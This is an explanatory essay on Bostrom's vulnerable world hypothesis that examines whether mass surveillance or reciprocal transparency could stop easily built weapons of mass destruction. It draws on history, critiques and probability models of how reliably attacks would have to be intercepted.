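# Can Surveillance or Transparency Prevent Catastrophic Misuse of Easily Built Weapons?

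## The problem of easily built weapons and the proposal to watch everyone

The most destructive weapons are hard to make. Nine states have nuclear bombs, and as far as anyone knows, no group outside a government has ever had one. Philosophers and other writers on catastrophic risk have asked what would happen if a discovery let almost anyone destroy a city or start a deadly pandemic. One proposal is to watch people closely enough to stop each attempt before it succeeds. The state might do the watching, or everyone might be able to watch everyone else, including officials. Judging whether either arrangement could be reliable enough draws on philosophy, statistics, criminology and the history of arms control.

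### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear scientist of the day, had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more. Both reactors and atomic bombs depend on it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a version of this story in which Szilard realized that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, put together in a certain way, would produce a nuclear explosion. Physics does not allow this, but Bostrom used the imagined case, which he called "easy nukes", to ask what anyone could have done next.

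Szilard first tries secrecy. He asks the physicists most likely to have the same idea to stop publishing. If he withholds his reason, few of them will listen, and if he gives it, he has spread the secret. Suppose that Albert Einstein then helps him convince President Roosevelt, and the United States bans nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. Universities close their physics departments. The expelled researchers now have good reason to discuss what the danger might be, and some guess correctly. One tells a colleague to show that he knows, another publishes in protest against the ban, a careless employee reveals something, and a spy takes the secret abroad. Even if no American ever talks, scientists in other countries will make the same discovery themselves.

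The real history supports much of this. Szilard patented the chain reaction and in 1934 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep the idea of an atomic bomb from the public, according to Physics World's profile *Leo Szilard*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizing a case study by the researcher Katja Grace in *New report* (2015), was less certain of his motive. It wrote that he may have wanted to bring the idea to the military's attention, and that the patent achieved neither aim. His appeals to colleagues worked better. They kept many sensitive results out of print until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. On Grace's account, that paper led several powers to start weapons programmes. Her conclusions were not separately vetted. Physicists did eventually censor themselves. In Physics Today's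 *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart dated the first concerted attempt to the spring of 1939 and fairly complete censorship to more than a year later.

So secrecy failed as a barrier but may have been useful as a delay. Grace judged that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, though this may have made little difference, because that project fell far behind the American one for other reasons. Delay is worth having when the remaining work takes years and many factories, but much less so when someone could finish it in an afternoon with a battery.

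The other obvious measure is to take away the materials. Bostrom thinks governments would be willing to do this after a few cities had been destroyed, but could not do it thoroughly. Civilization depends too heavily on metal to give it up. Shards of glass would lie about the landscape long after a government banned glass and confiscated windowpanes, and some people would hide their batteries before it could seize them. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists, people with a grievance and people who merely wanted to see what would happen would go on destroying cities. In Bostrom's milder version, society ends up without electricity or glass, and the ban is enforced with informers, police raids and summary execution of anyone caught with the materials. In the harsher version, society breaks into factions that fight with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble another, and people who later rebuild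 still face the danger because the knowledge of how to make the weapons survives.

In the actual world, nuclear bombs are hard to build because nobody can buy the key materials at a hardware shop. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, uranium must be mined, processed and enriched, while plutonium comes from irradiating uranium in a reactor and reprocessing the spent fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert such material to weapons, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* cites 8 kilograms for plutonium; for highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kilograms of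 the isotope uranium-235.

Producing enough material for the first nuclear weapons took an industrial effort. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* estimates that the wartime American bomb programme had spent about $1.19 billion at its Oak Ridge site by the end of 1945, nearly $1 billion of it on two plants for separating uranium. By contrast, Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) estimates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. The main difficulty happens to lie in producing the material, which gave governments a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, machine or service that a dangerous project needs and that they can monitor instead of monitoring people. Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario has no chokepoint, which is why he turns to watching people.

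### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, so continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless society leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

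Bostrom defines that condition, which is more or less the present world, by three features. The first is a limited capacity for preventive policing, which means detecting and stopping a forbidden act before its completion rather than punishing it afterwards. Murders still happen, for example, even though every state forbids them and nearly all citizens approve of the ban. The second is limited global governance, in that no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. The third is a wide range of motives. Many people care a good deal about money, status and comfort, but a small share, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. No threat of punishment can deter these people, so if they had easy nukes, a society would have to stop them before they used them.

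"Civilizational devastation" means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed less than half that share of the world's people, and world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. With about eight billion people alive, the first criterion means some 1.2 billion deaths, equal to the entire population of 400 cities of three million each. Easy nukes might meet the economic criterion sooner, because people would abandon cities that had not yet been attacked.

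Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen has proposed a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, according to which such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if society stays as it is. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a range with many positions between them.

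Preventive policing is aimed mainly at one kind of black ball, the Type-1 vulnerability. This is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. Other black balls would tempt governments to strike first, or reward millions of people for small harms that add up. Watching private citizens does little to reduce a government's temptation to strike first.

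### How ease trades off against destructiveness

A weapon can create a Type-1 vulnerability even if it is not trivially easy to build, and even if a single use would not end civilization. Bostrom gives two examples. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people working for a year can produce one bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons. Terrorist organizations with money and patience would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom thinks this case might fall short of a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a team of the same size and skill working for a year can produce a biological agent that can kill billions from a single point of release. One successful team anywhere could cause this catastrophe, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

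The two cases involve the same effort but get different verdicts, because the verdict depends on how many successful attacks it takes to cause devastation and how many people are able and willing to attempt one. A technology qualifies if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. In the original easy-nukes case, no individual could destroy civilization, because carrying hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities unnoticed would be very hard even if each bomb were simple to make. The danger comes from hundreds of people acting separately, who need not even know of one another. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide. He bases this on his judgement about the variety of human character and offers no measurement.

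### Two proposals for watching

Under state surveillance with preventive policing, officials do the watching. In Bostrom's sketch of an extreme form, the High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the device off only where other sensors cover the space, as they do in most indoor places. Bostrom adds safeguards, such as blurring bodies in the images and closely monitoring the officers, but the public does not see the images.

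Reciprocal transparency opens surveillance to everyone. The term comes from *The Transparent Society* by the physicist and novelist David Brin (1998), who feared surveillance in the hands of too few people more than surveillance itself. The book's first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, compares two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, any citizen can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters and the control room, and an arresting officer behaves carefully because strangers are watching her. Homes remain private in this open city, and Brin's examples of crime are muggings and shoplifting, so whether the system could stop somebody from building a weapon indoors is a separate question from whether it could restrain the police.

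### Measuring whether the watching works

Three quantities determine how well either system could perform. One is the interception probability, *r*, which is the chance that the watchers detect and stop a given attempt in time. If *r* is 0.99, about ten of every 1,000 attempts to destroy a city succeed. That would be an unprecedented catastrophe, though civilization could perhaps survive it. About ten of every 1,000 attempts at bio-doom would also succeed, and even one success would be too many. A high average interception probability can also mislead, because attempts do not always succeed or fail independently. A single flaw in the system may let many through at once, which is called correlated failure.

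The base rate is the share of real plotters in the population that the system screens, perhaps one in a million if Bostrom's guess is roughly right. The false positive rate is the share of harmless people, or harmless acts, that the system wrongly flags. In a city of ten million people with ten plotters, even a false positive rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 10,000 innocent suspects. Bostrom supposes that after the loss of a few great cities the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even to achieve that ratio in this city, the system would have to catch all ten plotters with a false positive rate of about one in 10,000.

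No society has faced such a technology, so there is no record of how such a system performs. The nearest precedents Bostrom gives are peoples destroyed by others' inventions, as when European ships and weapons reached the Americas and Australia. He attributes humanity's escape so far to luck. Nielsen argues that even if nobody and nothing has hit upon a simple recipe for catastrophe by accident, that is weak evidence about what a deliberate search might find, because chance explores very few of the possible arrangements of matter, while people who understand what they are looking for can search directly.

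The evidence is therefore all indirect. Thought experiments such as easy nukes can show what follows from an assumption but not whether it is true. Mathematical models calculate the chance of survival from the number of plotters and a value of *r*. Error rates measured in existing screening programmes give some idea of what false positive rates are attainable, and prisons, police states and other heavily watched places give some idea of how much crime and violence persists under close observation. Case histories of people who tried to commit mass murder record what did and did not give them away. Arms-control inspectors have decades of experience watching materials and states rather than individuals. The conduct of police forces and intelligence services gives some indication of how the watchers would use their power.

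## What the easy-nukes thought experiment shows

The easy-nukes case can show which responses would still be open to a society facing such a weapon. Bostrom says a society "stabilizes" a vulnerability when it changes the semi-anarchic default condition enough that the dangerous technology no longer leads to catastrophe. He considers the ways of doing this, rejects most because they would fail against at least some black balls, and keeps the rest.

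### The argument by elimination

Bostrom spreads the reasoning over several sections of his paper. In order, it runs:

1. Suppose that someone discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction, that the knowledge spreads, and that the materials are everywhere.
2. Society could in principle respond by restricting technological development, by changing what people want, by policing so well that it stops every attempt, or by governing the world effectively.
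3. Halting technology altogether is unrealistic and would be a disaster in itself, while slowing the dangerous branches only buys time.
4. Changing people's motives fails because a few unchanged people would be enough.
5. Censoring information, restricting materials, deterring attackers and taking more care each help against some dangers but fail against others.
6. That leaves preventive policing.
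7. Some states may refuse to police their citizens this way, and others may have reasons of their own to attack, so policing at home needs effective global governance beside it.

Bostrom's definition of technology includes scientific ideas and ways of organizing institutions, so giving it up would mean ending nearly all inventive work everywhere. He counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He does favour giving up particular lines of research, such as laser enrichment of uranium, because a cheaper or more compact process would weaken the barrier that keeps nuclear weapons scarce. More generally, he recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Delaying a dangerous technology by even a month can matter if the danger would last until a defence is ready. But delay does not solve the problem if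 attack keeps its advantage over defence however far technology advances.

Bostrom's case against censorship also draws on examples other than Szilard's difficulties. In the United States, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies block a patent and order the inventor to keep quiet, but it does not bind an inventor who never applies for one. American agencies tried and failed to stop the publication of strong encryption methods in the 1970s and 1980s. When scientists debated publicly whether to publish certain research on avian flu, the debate may have drawn more attention to the results than publication would have. Bostrom admits that this record is biased, since a fully successful suppression would leave no public trace. Even so, censorship cannot stop somebody else from making the same discovery.

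In the easy-nukes scenario, governments have no material they could withdraw, and the apocalyptic residual by definition cannot be deterred. If one laboratory becomes more careful, the others can carry on as before. A risk assessment lowers the risk only if somebody acts on it, and it may even spread the dangerous information.

All of these measures fail only as general solutions. Bostrom recommends several as partial protection, including background checks in some biological laboratories and stricter rules on whom biotechnology suppliers may sell to. His conclusion is about a society that wants protection against any future invention, including a weapon nobody has yet imagined.

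### Why halving the number of attackers might achieve little

Bostrom thinks halving the number of would-be mass murderers in a society would more plausibly reduce Type-1 risk by 5 or 10 per cent than by half, because nobody knows in advance how destructive the new weapon will be. Given a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people, he considers the true figure roughly equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive.

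Reaching the 1.2 billion deaths that count as devastation would take 1,200 attackers at a million deaths each, 120 at ten million, 12 at a hundred million, two at a billion, and one in the last case. If each of the roughly 8,000 people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual succeeded once, civilization would be devastated in all five cases, and the same would be true if there were only 4,000 of them.

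Halving the number of willing attackers does help if the range of possible weapons includes less destructive ones. Bostrom gives no calculation for his estimate, but a simple one reproduces it. Let *A* be the number of willing attackers and *N* the number needed to devastate civilization. If *N* is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between 1 and some very large number *M*, the chance that there are enough attackers is log *A* / log *M*. Halving *A* therefore cuts the risk by the fraction log 2 / log *A*. For 8,000 attackers this is 7.7 per cent, near the middle of Bostrom's range. To halve the risk, a society would have to reduce the 8,000 to about 90.

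The result depends on the assumption about *N*. If people knew that a particular weapon would take about 5,000 successful attacks to bring civilization down, cutting the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 could save it. But Bostrom's estimate is for a society that has to prepare before it knows which weapon it will face. He also allows for a period, perhaps of several years, in which only trained people in certain laboratories could use a new technology. Screening those people could then make a real difference, because there would be so few.

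### How the High-tech Panopticon would work

Bostrom deliberately gave the parts of his imagined surveillance system Orwellian names, as a reminder of how it might be used. The wearable recorder, called a "freedom tag", continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. Software interprets the recording in real time, using cues such as the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. Suspicious feeds go to a "patriot monitoring station", an office complex staffed day and night, where a "freedom officer" watches on several screens and listens through headphones.

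The officer can then intervene, and police may arrest the few people who carry on after repeated warnings. The system can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. Encryption would not protect a plotter, because the cameras would capture what he typed and what appeared on his screen.

In one variant, the software sends an anonymized clip to a hundred randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the full version if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. That would be far less intrusive, but it would require identifying dangerous people before they did anything.

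Bostrom says that whether such a system could stop an attack depends on how long the attacker needs to prepare, how observable the preparations are, and whether the watchers can distinguish them from conduct that society wants to allow. He does not apply these questions to his own cases, and for easy nukes the answers are not encouraging. An attacker might need only minutes. A camera would show the glass, the metal and the battery, but ordinary kitchens contain them too. The attacker does nothing unusual until he starts arranging them into a weapon, and the police may then have too little time to reach him.

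Surveillance has more chances to detect preparations for moderately easy bio-doom, because five people need a year, during which they have to meet, obtain equipment and practise. But their work may look much like legitimate biology. Bostrom considers it plausible that a state making full use of today's technology could stabilize "a considerable chunk" of Type-1 vulnerabilities. He does not say which ones, or give evidence about how well existing systems recognize dangerous activity.

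To detect easy nukes, the software's designers would also need a description of the forbidden arrangement, and the officers would need to recognize it on a screen. A government still hoping to keep the recipe secret would have to share it with a very large staff. If the recipe were already public, sharing it would not matter, but every member of the apocalyptic residual could then have it too.

### What US$140 a year would buy

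Bostrom writes that if the cost of monitoring one person fell to around US$140 a year, everyone in the world could be monitored continuously for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He assumes the US$140 figure and does not estimate what the tags, data storage, officers and police units would cost.

Whether US$140 per person is less than 1 per cent of world GDP depends on the year and on how GDP is measured. In 2019, with about 7.7 billion people, the bill would have been about $1.1 trillion. That was about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (a little under $90 trillion) and about 0.8 per cent at purchasing-power rates, which adjust for lower prices in poorer countries (more than $130 trillion). World GDP has since grown to between $110 trillion and $120 trillion at market rates and around $200 trillion at purchasing-power rates. For today's population of more than eight billion,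 the same price per person comes to about 1 per cent on the first measure and less than 0.6 per cent on the second.

Bostrom's claim was therefore slightly wrong at market exchange rates when he published it, but right at purchasing-power rates. Neither rate is ideal, because governments would buy cameras and computer chips at close to world prices but pay officers local wages. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the US$140 figure.

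That price would also limit how much of the recording people could review. If half of it paid for officers at US$14,000 a year each, including their desks and managers, there would be one officer for every 200 people. Keeping one seat occupied around the clock takes about four officers, so there would be one officer on duty for every 800 or so wearers. That officer could review each person for five minutes about once every three days. Software would have to assess more than 99.8 per cent of the recording without human review.

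Bostrom adds that the system would plausibly pay for itself, since it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. His claim assumes that the system works as advertised, so the projected savings are not evidence that it would.

### Why the system would have to come before the discovery

Bostrom argues that even a government that accepts all this should not wait for a dangerous discovery before building a surveillance system. A reliable system could take many years to build, and political support for it could take longer to win, while the warning might last only hours or days. He imagines that a leading laboratory published a paper last week and that a blogger seeking readers is now explaining how anyone could use its result to kill on a vast scale. A system started on the day of the post would be ready much too late.

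International agreement might take even longer. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and they could have greatly reduced the danger by scrapping most of their weapons. Instead, the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, by Bostrom's estimate, and achieved only limited disarmament. He acknowledges that states successfully cooperated under the Montreal Protocol to control chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but he does not think it safe to assume that governments will cooperate in time.

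With easy nukes, the loss of a few cities might serve as a warning, because it would make the need for action obvious while leaving most of civilization standing. Bio-doom might come without warning, since the first successful release could be the catastrophe. The public is therefore most likely to support action when society can survive some delay.

As a compromise, Bostrom proposes building the capacity for surveillance and interception in advance without using it anywhere near fully. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk of tyranny even if nobody intends to use it fully. To reduce the risk, he suggests structured transparency, which reveals only the information needed for a stated purpose. Several independent parties would have to consent before the system could operate.

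These safeguards do not remove one difficulty in the timing argument. A system built before the discovery cannot be designed around the signs of that particular weapon. It could recognize known dangers and perhaps flag unusual behaviour. Its operators could also add new instructions after the discovery, and having the cameras already in place would save years of construction, but success would then depend on somebody understanding the weapon and updating the software before the first attacker acted.

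### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom concludes that there is a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. He says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, which he leaves open. He offers no overall judgement on whether the world should build these powers.

He also says the argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as destroying a city. It does not support policing opinions or private habits, except where this helps create that ability. He warns that surveillance could help despots stay in power and make people more conventional, but says little about these dangers because he thinks they are already well known.

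The economist Robin Hanson disputed that last decision in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a response to an early version of the paper. Bostrom says he looked only for unappreciated benefits of stronger governance, and Hanson argued that somebody should look equally hard for unappreciated drawbacks. This objection explains why a *pro tanto* reason for surveillance cannot settle policy, though it does not refute the case for surveillance.

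### Whether there is reason to expect such a weapon

Hanson also questioned the belief, then common among people in technology, that small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage. He had seen no data series showing this trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a lone person could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors cause. Sandberg had compared weapons on an index of theoretical lethality. Lethality rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

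This is useful evidence against the claim of steady growth, and anyone who thinks easy mass destruction would continue a rising trend should show that the trend exists. But Bostrom does not rely on one, because a black ball could come from a single discovery that earlier figures gave no sign of. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy and knew explosives well, was confident that the atomic bomb would never go off. A record of conventional explosives would have given him little reason to think otherwise.

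Nielsen uses an imaginary planet to show that a world could be vulnerable without its inhabitants suspecting it. The planet has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, and its sand is made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Fire is almost unknown there until someone learns enough chemistry to light the sand. The magnesium then burns by taking oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire spreads across the planet. Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry. If it holds, the example has one advantage over easy nukes, which is that it doesn't require different laws of physics. But it is not evidence of how likely Earth is to have a similar weakness.

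Nielsen doubts that anyone could test the hypothesis in the usual way. It covers all possible future technologies, far more than anyone could explore, and the danger of each depends on what else exists when it arrives. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and flame-resistant materials. He thinks people can still judge how plausible the hypothesis is from what they know of fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons, but notes that their judgements vary with their training. Physicists are used to finding surprising behaviour in simple systems, and may expect it where economists would not.

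Hanson's remaining worry is about extreme cases, and he borrows the lawyers' warning that bad cases make bad law. An unlikely catastrophe that stronger government would prevent has to be weighed against one that it would cause, and nobody has good figures for either. Bostrom's rule that the reason for surveillance grows with the probability of the hypothesis is sensible, but without an estimate of that probability, the rule can't be used to work out how much surveillance the reason could justify. The easy-nukes thought experiment can't supply that estimate because the case is invented.

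### Whether the list of alternatives is complete

An argument by elimination works only if its list of options is complete. The astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes two additions in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply written for the journal that published Bostrom's paper. One is to map the space of possible technologies, so that people could find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He compares general despair about controlling technology to the despair of a driver who knows nothing about engines. A good mechanic doesn't need to remember every part of a car, because he knows how the main groups of parts fit together and which ones tend to fail.

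The comparison makes the proposal look better than it is, because a mechanic has seen many cars break down, while nobody has seen a civilization destroyed by a black ball of its own making. Ćirković answers the objection that the project is impossible by listing eminent people who wrongly called something impossible, including Orville Wright, who said that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. The list shows that sceptics can be wrong, but not that this project is feasible. A good map would also be dangerous, because attackers could use it to decide where to look. Mapping might still help steer funding away from some hazards, and Ćirković grants that it could count as part of what Bostrom calls more caution and risk assessment.

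His other proposal is to shrink the apocalyptic residual by reducing totalitarianism, which would not require watching anyone. He argues that the residual is not a fixed group and that totalitarian rule helps to create it. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, and this creates more people who want to destroy the world, surveillance would increase the danger it is meant to reduce.

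The mechanism is plausible, but Ćirković supports it mainly with a novel and general writing on totalitarianism, and he offers no count of would-be mass killers under different kinds of government. In the novel, Ye's chief collaborator is an American driven to the same end by radical environmentalism. The size of the effect also matters. If surveillance stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, it would lose its whole benefit only if it made attempts a hundred times as common. A system that missed many attempts could do more harm than good with a much smaller increase. Ćirković concedes in a note that in an unlucky world the Panopticon or something like it could be necessary. His own proposals are steps to take first, and he presents them as additions to Bostrom's.

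In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Maxwell Tabarrok used a model of the urn to argue that broad and rapid technological progress can lower the risk of drawing a black ball. He also argued that a global surveillance state might fail to reduce existential risk and could even increase it. Bostrom partly agrees with the second point. He accepts in a note that stronger policing or stronger global governance might in theory raise civilization's total vulnerability, for example by producing leaders more prone to foolish decisions. Whether fast progress lowers the risk depends largely on whether protection against the weapon is possible and arrives before the weapon or soon after it.

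Protection is the most important alternative missing from Bostrom's list of specific countermeasures. Elsewhere in his paper, he writes that a vulnerability closes once society can affordably prevent the weapon from doing unacceptable damage, and he calls for more work on disease monitoring and air filters. With good enough protection, a society would not have to find every attacker. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, discusses this strategy as defensive acceleration. It warns that the strategy may be hopeless, because it would have to work against every kind of weapon and some future technologies may be much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. Bostrom suspects that no protective technology may be possible against nuclear explosions. Defence may work better against some pathogens. If so, the case for surveillance is weaker for bio-doom than for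 easy nukes, although a single failure of surveillance would do the most harm in bio-doom.

Nielsen suspects there are other ways out but does not name them, because he is not yet sure which is most promising. His suspicion is a reason to doubt that the list is complete, but it adds no options until someone names one.

### Whether watching everyone is necessary

How much Bostrom claims here is disputed. A reader defending him in a comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* held that he calls mass surveillance necessary only for a biological black ball so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions. But in his paper's policy summary, Bostrom makes the broader claim that a general capacity to deal with weapons that suddenly empower individuals "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He is more careful elsewhere, writing that such policing "may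 thus be necessary" for a Type-1 vulnerability. For the biological case, he requires continuous surveillance "or whatever other mechanisms" would prevent misuse with nearly perfect reliability.

Given how he sets up the case, somebody has to stop the attackers before they act, because many people can make the weapon, some of them cannot be deterred, nobody can remove the materials and there is no defence. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the similar but more general point that preventing the killing of all humanity requires the power to prevent it to exist somewhere, "whether centralized or decentralized". The paper calls this a tautology and leaves open who should hold the power.

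Bostrom has made a strong case that, under the assumptions of easy nukes, society would need to intercept attackers very reliably. He has not shown that universal surveillance, with a recording device on every person, is the only way to do so against every Type-1 vulnerability, or that the actual world needs it. A society might instead monitor only certain people, places or activities, or its members might watch one another. These narrower methods look weak in easy nukes, because anyone could build the bomb in any room, but they would have a much better chance against a technology that required unusual skill or a rare machine.

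Nielsen thinks the High-tech Panopticon is worth considering only if the hypothesis is very likely to be true and a catastrophic technology is close. But he asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as those people in liberal societies now have. By "provable" he means mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He describes this goal but does not offer a design. He notes that most surveillance has developed with little outside oversight or competition, and that its operators have rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives. He finds this encouraging because it means obvious improvements have not been tried. He mentions Brin's *The Transparent Society* only in a footnote and does not say whether the public should see what the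 watchers see.

### Whether it would be sufficient

Bostrom writes that preventive policing and global governance together "would be sufficient to stabilize most vulnerabilities". For Type-1 vulnerabilities this is close to true by definition, because he defines preventive policing as the capacity to prevent, with extremely high reliability, any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act. If every state had this capacity, they would stop nearly all attackers.

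Bostrom does not show that any real system could prevent such attacks. He describes the tags and the officers, but he does not estimate how often the software would miss an attack or how quickly the police would arrive. He concedes that a well-intentioned system might have bugs or design flaws that appeared only after a period of normal operation. These could cause a correlated failure, and a public that trusted the system might by then have neglected its other defences.

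Bostrom's own reasoning about motives shows how much depends on those missing numbers. A police force that stopped half of all attempts would reduce successful attacks by as much as halving the number of attackers. Bostrom thinks halving the attackers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, so by his reasoning a Panopticon that stopped half of all attempts would reduce it by about the same amount. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes surveillance among the technologies that may prevent harm when many people have access to advanced AI, and it lists the conditions under which it could work as a research question.

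## How reliable prevention would have to be

How many attempts the watchers would have to stop depends on how many people try, how many successful attempts a society could survive, and how long the danger lasts. Bostrom gives no figure for the reliability he has in mind. Basic probability theory gives one that ranges from demanding to nearly impossible to achieve, depending mainly on how much damage one successful attempt does.

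### The chance that nobody ever does it

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, made the basic argument without a formula in *When Technology Overtakes Security*, a 2013 essay on Schneier on Security. He argued that as a group grows and it gets easier for one member to destroy it, it becomes almost certain that someone will. The group is now everyone on Earth, so safety depends on "the weakest-controlled member of the weakest-controlled country". Schneier expected frightened governments to adopt constant surveillance and arrest people before they acted, but he also expected somebody to get through, because "no security is perfect". In *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*, published there in 2022, he concluded that if a small group can destroy the species, sooner or later one will.

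The physician John Sotos expressed much the same idea as an equation in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). Let *E* be the number of people who could each end civilization, and *P* the chance that each of them tries and succeeds in a given year. The probability that one person does not end civilization that year is then 1 − *P*. If the *E* people act independently, civilization survives the year with probability (1 − *P*)^*E*, and *y* years with probability (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*).

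When *P* is tiny, the probability that civilization survives *y* years is almost exactly e^(−*EPy*), where e is about 2.718. This probability falls to one half after ln 2 / (*EP*) years, or about 0.7/(*EP*). That is the median survival time, by which civilization is as likely as not to have ended.

Suppose that 10,000 people are able to build and use a catastrophic weapon, and that each has a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so successfully in any year. The combined risk is about one in 1,000 per year, which adds up to 1 per cent within about 10 years and 50 per cent after about 700. The annual risk depends on the number of people multiplied by each person's chance, so a million people with a one-in-a-billion chance each would be equally dangerous. If the million each had a one-in-ten-million chance, the total risk would reach 50 per cent in about seven years.

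Sotos used PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, to estimate *E*, the number of people who might be able to make something that ended civilization. Even with optimistic assumptions about human behaviour, he calculated a median lifespan for human civilization of decades to centuries. His figure for *E* is much less certain than his algebra, because publishing work that uses certain methods doesn't mean someone could make such a thing.

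In this model, *P* combines the chance that someone tries with the chance that the attempt works. If *a* is the yearly chance that a capable person makes an attempt that would succeed if nobody stopped it, and *r* is the probability of interception, then *P* = *a*(1 − *r*) and the median becomes 0.7/(*Ea*(1 − *r*)). Stopping 99 per cent of attempts makes the median a hundred times longer, so 700 years would become 70,000. Each tenfold cut in the share of missed attempts makes the median ten times longer, so imperfect interception still helps. Interception would have to be perfect only if society wanted to be safe for ever and the number of attempts per year never fell.

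Joshua Cooper argued in an earlier paper, *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), that any species able to travel in space will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and will destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone.

Both authors present their arguments as a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe seems to have room for many civilizations but shows no sign of any. Sotos calculates that if half of the remaining civilizations die out in each median survival time, only one in 10^24 would be left after 80 of these periods. Self-destruction would have to be extremely reliable to explain the silence. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that it would explain little if only 99 per cent of civilizations destroyed themselves. But Sotos's figure depends on every civilization facing the same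 unchanging risk. If one in a million reduced its risk to zero, about one in a million would survive, far more than one in 10^24.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* also argues that, when the scientific uncertainties are treated properly, it is not at all unlikely that humanity is alone in the observable universe. If that is right, the absence of any sign of other civilizations needs no special explanation, gives no reason for pessimism about human survival, and cannot be used to estimate *P*.

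### Eight thousand attempts

The illustrative calculation below assumes that each of the 8,000 people whom Bostrom's guess would put in the apocalyptic residual makes one attempt, independently of the others. It is not a published forecast, and only the histories of people who have sought mass death can show whether so many would try.

If there are *A* attempts, an average of *A*(1 − *r*) succeed, and the chance that none succeeds is *r*^*A*. For 8,000 attempts, the results are:

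| Interception probability | Average number of successes | Chance that no attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 92% |
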